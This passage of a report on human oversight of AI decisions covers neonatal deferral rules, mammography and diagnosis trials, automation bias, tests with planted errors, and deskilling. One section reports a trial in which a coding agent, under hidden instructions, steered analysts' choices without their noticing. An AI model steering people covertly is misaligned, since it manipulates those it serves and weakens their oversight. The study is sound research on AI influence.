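The arrangements so far need at least one nurse for every infant. Deferral saves her time by letting the model decide some cases alone. The rule is to pass a case to a person when

model's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking.

Loss measures how bad a mistake is. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) traces the rule to work by Chow in 1970 and presents it as the best possible rule for a given model.

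Suppose the hospital assigns a loss of 20 to a missed infection, 1 to a needless blood test and 0.1 to the nurse's time. The nurse misses 20% of infections and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy infants. The model estimates that an infant has a 4% risk of infection. Clearing the infant has an expected loss of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, and ordering a test has an expected loss of 0.96 × 1 = 0.96, so without the nurse the model would clear the infant. The nurse's expected loss is 0.04 × 0.2 × 20 + 0.96 × 0.1 × 1, or about 0.26. Adding her time brings it to 0.36, well below 0.8, so the model should pass the case to her.

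| Estimated risk | Model's expected loss | Nurse's expected loss plus her time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | Model |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 | Nurse |
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.54 | Model |

With these costs, the nurse would see infants with a risk between about 1.2% and 16%. Above 16%, the model should order the test without her review, because she might wrongly cancel it. The example assumes that her error rates are the same at every level of risk, which is unlikely, since infants near the borderline are probably harder for her to judge too.

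A simpler version of the rule leaves out the person's expected loss and gives the person every case where the model's uncertainty is high enough. This wastes a nurse's time on infants about whom she would be equally unsure.

Both versions fail if the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Suppose the model in the 1,000-case table passes 200 infants to the nurse. If its confidence is uninformative, those 200 are effectively a random sample. They will include about 18 of the 90 infants that only the nurse gets right and 28 of the 140 that only the model gets right, so accuracy falls from 85% to 84%. If its confidence were informative enough that the 200 included 60 of the 90 and only 20 of the 140, accuracy would rise to 89%. The rules that Shi and colleagues tested failed because they lacked such an informative signal.

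The hospital also needs to know how accurate the nurse is on each kind of case, but under deferral it gets her answers only for the cases it sends her. It can fill this gap by sending her a few randomly chosen cases that the model would normally decide. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) adds that a system that asks an expert can learn to correct the answer instead of adopting it unchanged. This is in effect averaging, but only for the cases where asking is worthwhile.

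### A field test in breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested triage by a model in a national screening programme. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The score therefore determined only the number of radiologists, and the AI never cleared a woman alone. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

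*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection and workload figures come from an earlier analysis, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
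| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without. The trial aimed to show that the AI arrangement was not substantially worse, and these results were enough to show that. They were not enough to show that it reduced interval cancers, because the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher.

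Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so many of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Finding them also raises the share of cancers found at screening, even if no woman avoids an interval cancer.

Still, this is strong evidence that a hospital can save a lot of expert time without losing accuracy. The trial introduced the triage and the marks on the images together, so it's less clear which of them produced this result.

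The risk score is also less reliable for the cancers that screening misses. The AI version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged at 44.5%. Some interval cancers may not have been visible on the earlier image, so the AI may not have been wrong about all of them. But a hospital that let the model clear low-scoring images without a human reader would be relying on the model alone to catch the cancers it detects least well.

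Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the judgements independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that its radiologists didn't see the AI's results, and that a high enough AI score sent a mammogram to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04, plausibly between 1.00 and 1.09), and the AI alone found nearly as many (0.98). In a Korean study with one radiologist per mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. These studies compared different things, so their results can't be used to rank the arrangements, but each arrangement was workable in a real screening programme.

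### Doctors with language models

Trials that compare doctors with and without a language model often leave out the model on its own, so they cannot show whether the doctor improved on it. Three that allow the comparison gave these scores:

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% or 82% | 87% |
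| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 88% |

In the first trial, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports an adjusted difference of 2 points between the groups, with a plausible range of −4 to 8, and calls the comparison with the model alone exploratory. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores for managing patients by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the physicians with GPT-4 again did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

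*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the cases from the first trial with a customised GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with the doctor's and criticised both. It randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first averaged 85% and those who saw it second 82%, but the trial was too small to establish a difference of 3 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw it first scored 8.9 points higher, with a plausible range of about 1 to 16.

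Going second also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened even though the AI was instructed to disregard the doctor's answer. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the doctor and the model each answer, in either order, before either is shown the other's answer.

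The doctors in this trial gained much more from AI than those in the first trial. Everett and colleagues attribute this to the customised design, which is plausible, but their participants were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the first trial. The score for the AI alone is based on just 30 responses and did not differ clearly from that of the assisted doctors.

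In an updated version of *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) describe a similar test they ran in April 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.4. They asked 101 physicians to write plans for cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Physicians with access to AI did better than those without, but worse than the leading models alone. Those with access sent the assistant fewer than two messages per case on average and often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

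If the physicians had added all the assistant's suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant. This was calculated afterwards, but it suggests a simple arrangement for open-ended work, in which the doctor and the model each write a list and the doctor has to give a reason for removing anything. This rule suits the task because most of the severe errors in the AI systems' advice were omissions.

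These trials used written cases, so no patient was at risk. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients when the officers had AI help and 2.0% when they did not, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. No group was treated on the model's advice alone, so the trial cannot show whether the AI's advice added little or the officers rarely used it. Higher scores on written cases may also produce only small benefits for patients, since most recover anyway.

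### Explanations and feedback

An explanation can make bad advice more convincing, even though it should help a person spot it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed 46 physicians an AI's answers to questions about skin disease, along with the sources it cited. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had accepted all its answers.

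When the physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34% of the time otherwise. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 where they saw one. Relying on the citations was reasonable, because the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others. But it also put the physicians at risk of accepting a wrong answer that a source seemed to support. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

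Other forms of explanation have also had limited success. Berger and colleagues compared the tie-breaker rule with 16 versions of explained advice, covering another 50,390 decisions. The rule did better than 11 of them, about as well as two and worse than three. The three that beat it were all tested on the hotel-review task, where people were close to guessing. Dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found no clear gain from either a language model's standard answer or a list of possible diagnoses.

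People may need to learn from results before explanations can help them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) reanalyzed the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 studies gave this feedback in any condition.

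The reanalysis used the same measure as before, the difference between the combination and the better of the two alone.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

The difference in the bottom row is the most interesting because it suggests that explanations harm people's decisions when people cannot check them and help when they can. But the +0.30 estimate is based on 24 results, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to +0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may also have differed in other ways.

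Earlier experiments found no evidence that outcomes alone taught people how to weigh the signs in a prediction task. Outcomes may still help people judge when to rely on a model, because learning when a model tends to be wrong may be easier than learning the task itself. In three studies with detailed records, people learned to follow a better AI over time, but only when they had useful information about when to trust it.

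An inventory game gives a more hopeful example. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants ordered stock over many rounds and saw how each decision turned out. Those who received a language model's recommendation and reasoning before each order scored 0.534 on a scale of profit, compared with 0.482 for the model alone and 0.464 when people only gave the model general guidance every four rounds. People could improve on the model partly because they noticed missing shipments that it failed to detect. The game used only three products, but it shows that people advised by a model can outperform it when they have something to add and can act on it in every round.

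A hospital could give neonatal nurses similar conditions by showing each one her own estimate, the model's estimate and the blood test result together, including for infants she had not been worried about.

The hospital can also compare most of these arrangements before adopting one. If two nurses and the model separately assess the same infants, and every infant has a blood test, the hospital can calculate how well the tie-breaker rule, averaging and deferral would have performed. It would have to test AI as advisor with real nurses, because seeing the advice changes their decisions.

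## Checking that the person catches the model's errors

A hospital can learn from ordinary shifts how often its nurses improve on a working model, but such a model makes few mistakes for them to catch. Suppose a software update makes it miss half the infections it used to find. A nurse whose overrides slightly lowered accuracy last week may now be the infants' only protection, if she stops trusting the model. Studies of people working with faulty systems have had mixed results, and comparing them helps explain when a reviewer is reliable.

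### Call screeners with a faulty risk score

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used a large set of administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. When the tool put a child's risk of removal from home near the top of the scale, it marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to override this.

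Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score on the screen differed from the correct score, usually by a little but sometimes by a lot. Nobody could ethically have arranged this as an experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the accident to compare calls that had similar scores on the screen but different correct scores.

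Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Their choices look sound, because the agency later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases in the first group and 15% of those in the second. Calls that should have carried the mandatory mark went to investigation at about the same rate whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

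The screeners gave less protection against scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. Below the top of the scale, they treated calls with scores that were too high much like correctly scored ones.

The screeners had not simply ignored the tool. After it arrived, the investigation rate for calls that deserved the mandatory mark rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But the results don't show that anyone recognised a wrong score, because a screener who weighs both the score and what the caller says will investigate more of the truly risky calls at any given score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which suggests that the screeners corrected individual cases without discovering that the tool was broken.

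### Automation bias and the heart-sound trial

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system despite available information that it is wrong. It is one cause of overreliance and takes two forms. A nurse might order treatment because of a false warning, or do nothing about a sick infant because no warning came. Much of the early research was on airline pilots, but doctors behave similarly. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong advice in 33 to 48% of cases. In a 2003 study, physicians read heart traces better with correct advice than without any, but far worse with wrong advice.

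A newer trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when a reliable system deteriorates. In it, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers describe them all as physicians, although 37.5% were final-year medical students. An AI gave a recommendation on each recording, and the researchers told participants that it had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had set its answers by hand, so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

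Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so in the last block they accepted its mistake 42% of the time, which is within the range of the old mammogram study. They did much better than the AI, so they made the system more robust. But from the second block on, they did worse than people judging the same recordings unaided.

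Half the participants, chosen at random, had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. This technique, called cognitive forcing, was meant to make the physicians harder to mislead. In the last block this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 14 points, so the trial is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it gives some reason to doubt that it helps much.

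This result does not fit well with four of the diagnostic studies described earlier, in which clinicians also gave their own answers first but kept most of their right answers when the AI disagreed. The heart-sound participants were less experienced on the whole, and the 96% figure may have made them doubt themselves. In the group that judged first, participants' confidence before seeing the AI's answer fell across the blocks, although their unaided accuracy did not.

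Given what they had been told, doubting themselves was reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

(0.96 × 0.2) ÷ (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) ≈ 0.86.

A physician who trusted the published accuracy should therefore have switched every time. The number of disagreements should have changed her mind. With the AI at 90% accuracy, she would expect to disagree with it on 2.6 of ten recordings, at 60% on 4.4, at 50% on 5, and at 0% on 8. The first increases are easy to mistake for bad luck, but if the AI were still 96% accurate, eight or more disagreements in ten would happen only about once in 5,500 attempts.

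Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

The trial's blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, and the mismatched pictures may have confused people instead of warning them. Participants also had no patient in front of them and almost no clinical information, so they lacked most of what a doctor would normally use to check a doubtful answer. A complete collapse within 40 cases is also unlike most failures on a ward, although a slower collapse would presumably be harder to notice.

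### Influence when neither answer is wrong

A model can influence a decision without making an error when more than one choice is defensible. For instance, a hospital could reasonably judge a new infection protocol by deaths or by days in intensive care. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts leave such choices to an AI agent.

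They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of estimating what an intervention changed. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, estimating what an advisory programme had done for farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices they faced along the way:

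| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Comparison | Adjust for differences in levels | Compare changes over time |
| Farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, never falsify data, and change its view if the data clearly supported the other option.

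The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An option's share of the choices was about 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival. All 50 analysts worked with an agent, so this compares the agent's two assigned sides, with no group of unaided analysts. It measures the agent's influence but doesn't measure how often analysts made errors, because both options were defensible and a reviewer could not have marked an analyst wrong even for following the agent every time.

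The agent's direct push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the four assigned sides alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Someone who steers the intermediate choices may therefore be able to influence the conclusion without arguing about it.

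Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, helps explain how this happened. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet. Having an opinion protected them only partly, since analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other.

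Their own accounts would not have revealed any of this. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. So a hospital that asks its staff how much they relied on the model will get unreliable answers, even from people who accurately remember their decisions.

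The agent was told to argue for one side, so 86% is a poor estimate of an ordinary assistant's influence. The study also used only one task and invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 people had started. But ordinary agents are not neutral either. Without an assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts use it, their studies could all lean the same way, whereas assigning the agent's side by coin flip at least spreads its influence in both directions.

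### The same mistake with a different label

People may also treat a mistake differently depending on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's five-part exercise, with a list of which parts were right or wrong and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four parts right, so a fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The rest saw one with only one part right, so a fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, then asked the teacher for a mark.

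| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark: colleague | Average distance: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The simple averages differ by 0.2 points. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. The label made no clear difference for lenient marks.

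They suggest that a strict machine seems competent. Their evidence is mixed. They asked about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given a mark, and teachers rated the human grader as more able in both scenarios. They also found the effect mainly among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, although the differences between these groups are uncertain. This is at least a reason not to assume that staff who are comfortable with AI will supervise it best.

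The suggested mark had a larger effect in the table than the label did. The suggestion was wrong by 3 points, and although the teachers could see the evidence against it, their marks were still between 1.4 and 1.9 points from the fair one, whoever had supposedly made the suggestion. Psychologists call it anchoring when a number that people see first pulls their own estimates towards it. Some teachers may have departed from the answer list for other reasons, such as giving credit for effort, but a similar pull on a nurse would weaken her review of any proposed answer, whether from a model or a colleague.

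### What helps a reviewer notice

The call screeners had independent evidence. They could hear the caller's account and open the family's records, which the fault in the score hadn't corrupted. The heart-sound participants had only the recording that the AI had supposedly analysed. A hospital should therefore ask, for each likely fault, whether it would also corrupt the evidence the reviewer uses. If a loose sensor feeds both the model and the monitor beside the cot, a nurse who checks the monitor will see the same false reading, but the fault won't affect what she sees when she looks at the infant's colour and breathing.

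A person who has independent evidence may still fail to correct the model's error. The teachers had the answer list in front of them, and the suggested mark still influenced many of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues also consider it important that the screeners had learned to make these decisions from the records alone before the tool arrived. Screeners hired later may not have that practice.

**Time** matters because reviewers need it to look things up. Studies cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks make overreliance worse. But extra time helps little if the reviewer has nothing new to consult. The heart-sound participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and they still relied too much on the model.

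**Visible signs of failure** are hard to provide because a model that fails by giving plausible answers looks much as it did before. Even the mismatched sounds and pictures did not make most participants conclude that the system had failed. One person rarely sees enough cases to recognise a pattern, but a computer can count disagreements across the whole ward. Having nurses record their answers before they see the model's makes this count possible, so it is useful even if it does not improve their final decisions. If nurses normally disagree with the model on 20 of every 100 infants and this week they disagreed on 40, someone should investigate before deciding that the nurses have become worse. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers watch for shifts across many patients, because a doctor under time pressure is badly placed to do so.

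These studies offer the least evidence about **rare errors**. If a model is wrong about 1 infant in 100, a nurse who reviews 30 cases per shift will encounter roughly one mistake every three shifts. In the studies, the heart-sound AI made one mistake in its first ten recordings, and the teachers judged a single exercise with an error in it. Long stretches of correct answers probably make people less careful. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. If nurses do the same, they will scrutinize confident mistakes the least, and a rule that passes only uncertain cases to a person would never send them those mistakes.

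### Planting known errors

A hospital can't predict from these studies how its own nurses will do with its own model. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) recommends that organisations hide known errors among the cases their staff review, count how many the staff find, and set limits beyond which the machine must hand over to a person. He doesn't give a detailed procedure, but one for the neonatal ward could go as follows.

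1. The hospital collects past cases in which a blood sample established whether the infant was infected, and runs the model on them.
2. It mixes cases the model got wrong with cases it got right. The mistakes should include missed infections as well as false alarms, because people may correct one kind better than the other.
3. It adds some technical failures, such as a disconnected sensor, a field full of zeros or another infant's record.
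4. Nurses review the cases at their usual pace, knowing that some contain planted errors but not which ones.
5. The hospital counts catches, which are wrong answers the nurse corrected, and false overrides, which are right answers she changed.

Step 1 uses the model's real mistakes because errors invented by flipping correct answers will mostly be ones that a nurse can see. A model trained on nurses' labels also makes mistakes that nurses share, and a test without those would overstate the catch rate.

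Both counts are necessary, since a nurse who rejected everything would catch every error. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the catch rate and f the false-override rate. For a yes-or-no question, the accuracy after review is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

Suppose a nurse catches 60% of the model's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers. If the model is right 98% of the time, her review lowers accuracy to 94.3%. If a fault reduces the model's accuracy to 50%, her review at the same rates raises it to 77.5%. A test on ordinary cases alone can therefore be misleading, because it misses how much she helps when the model is faulty. To avoid lowering the 98% model's accuracy, she would have to wrongly override no more than about 1.2% of its right answers. These figures count all mistakes equally, so a hospital that fears a missed infection far more than a needless blood test should give missed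 infections more weight.

The precision of the catch rate depends on the number of planted errors, not the total number of cases. For a margin of error m, the number required is about

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) ÷ m².

| Planted errors | Margin if nurses catch 50% | Margin if nurses catch 80% | Total cases, with 1 error in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points | ±16 points | 500 |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±8 points | 2,000 |
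| 400 | ±5 points | ±4 points | 8,000 |

About 100 planted errors is a reasonable minimum, enough to tell a ward that catches most errors from one that catches half. The 1,900 correct answers mixed in with them would give the false-override rate much more precisely, to within about 0.8 percentage points if the true rate is 3%. Even a perfect score on a short test is limited reassurance, because a team that catches all 30 of 30 planted errors could still have a true miss rate as high as 10%.

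The hospital could save time by making errors more common in the test than on the ward, but nurses who meet a mistake every few minutes will probably become more alert, making the measured catch rate too high. It would be better to split the work among ten nurses, each reviewing 200 cases with 10 errors. Ten errors would be too few to rate an individual nurse, since the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points. The 100 results together would also be less informative about nurses in general than 100 independent observations, because some nurses catch more errors than others. If the correlation between two results from the same nurse is 0.1, the hospital needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many planted errors for the same precision, or 190 instead of 100.

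A low catch rate can mean that the model misled the nurses or that the cases were hard. To find out which, the hospital can randomly hide the model's answer from half the nurses who see each planted error. If nurses get 75% of these cases right without the model's wrong answer and 60% right with it, the wrong answer lowered their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 150 judgements in each group, and more if each nurse contributes several.

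The hospital needs a separate test of whether nurses notice that the whole system has failed. In this test, the model works normally for a while and then deteriorates, and the hospital records whether each nurse reports a problem and after how many cases. Each nurse provides only one observation, however many infants she reviews. With 48 people, as in the heart-sound trial, a result of 12.5% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

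The hospital must not deliberately give a false all-clear for a real infant, who might then go untreated. It can test radiologists by mixing old images in with new ones, as long as a coordinator keeps the results out of patients' records. Testing bedside nurses is harder, because an old record has no infant to look at or lift. Using records alone would take away the nurses' best independent evidence and put them in the same position as the heart-sound participants. A simulated ward with a realistic mannequin would be fairer, though still imperfect. The hospital should compare the results with what nurses did when the model made real mistakes.

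When a choice has no right answer, the hospital can't use planted errors to measure the system's influence, but it can randomly vary which of two acceptable options the system recommends, as in the analysts' trial. Staff who choose the recommended option about half the time are deciding for themselves. If they choose it 86% of the time, whoever configures the recommendation is making most of the decisions, and the hospital should choose that person as carefully as it chooses its reviewers.

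## Maintaining skill and data, and deciding how much review to keep

A planted-error test measures how well the nurses catch mistakes at the time of the test. A year later they may be out of practice, because the model points out most infections before they do. The hospital may also have retrained the model on records that the model's own answers had influenced. Either change can unintentionally weaken the nurses' review.

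### Loss of skill among endoscopists

In a US survey, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried that they would lose skills by relying too much on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before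 and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

On the days with AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, about 3 points more than on the days without it. This was still below the rate before the AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if doctors who get used to AI do worse without it, earlier trials that compared colonoscopy with and without AI would have overstated the benefit. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals should be less affected by this problem, because it included 97 control facilities as well as 42 that had received an AI device. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose with the device whatever the doctor's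 skill.

The Polish study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that a busier schedule could explain the fall. He also doubts that doctors with about 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The patients were slightly younger in the second period, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

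In a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply have moved their attention to other parts of the task. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to this and other letters, describing their study as hypothesis-generating and calling for proper trials.

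A later Norwegian study did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
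|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. But the result for experienced doctors is still compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

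The studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would not help the hospital much, because if its model fails, the nurses on duty will have been using it recently, like the Polish doctors.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in detection without AI over three years of exposure to it at a Japanese centre. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed this but noted that developers of the AI system were on the study team. A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that in the same data, doctors working without AI found invasive cancers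 more than twice as often as doctors working with it. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may also have differed from the start. Even so, a hospital should count serious cases separately.

 

These results leave a loss of skill possible but unproven, so the hospital should guard against it. van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and auditing performance with and without AI separately. On the neonatal ward, a nurse could write down her own verdict on some infants before seeing the model's. This would give her practice and the hospital a record of her unaided accuracy, without depriving any infant of the benefit of the model's warning.

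Some lost skills may not matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery could not open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to. His example applies to skills that better technology has replaced, but not to the skills a nurse needs when her job is to catch the model's mistakes.

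### Learning with an assistant

A nurse who has worked with the model since her first day may never acquire the skill in the first place. Anthropic tested this risk with 52 mostly junior software engineers, who had to write two features using a programming library they did not know. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant, and afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and those who had coded by hand scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest for debugging, the skill that a person who checks AI-written code needs most. Anthropic suspects that the engineers without AI learned to debug by making more errors and fixing them.

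Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four engineers who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, almost as high as the average for engineers who had no AI. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to work, so those who asked questions may have been keener to learn. They also took the quiz straight after the task, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later. Still, the result is a good reason to have trainee nurses commit to a judgement first and then ask why the model's answer differs.

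The hospital needs these trainees for another reason too. In ten years they will be the experts whose labels train the model's successor.

### Labels that repeat the model's errors

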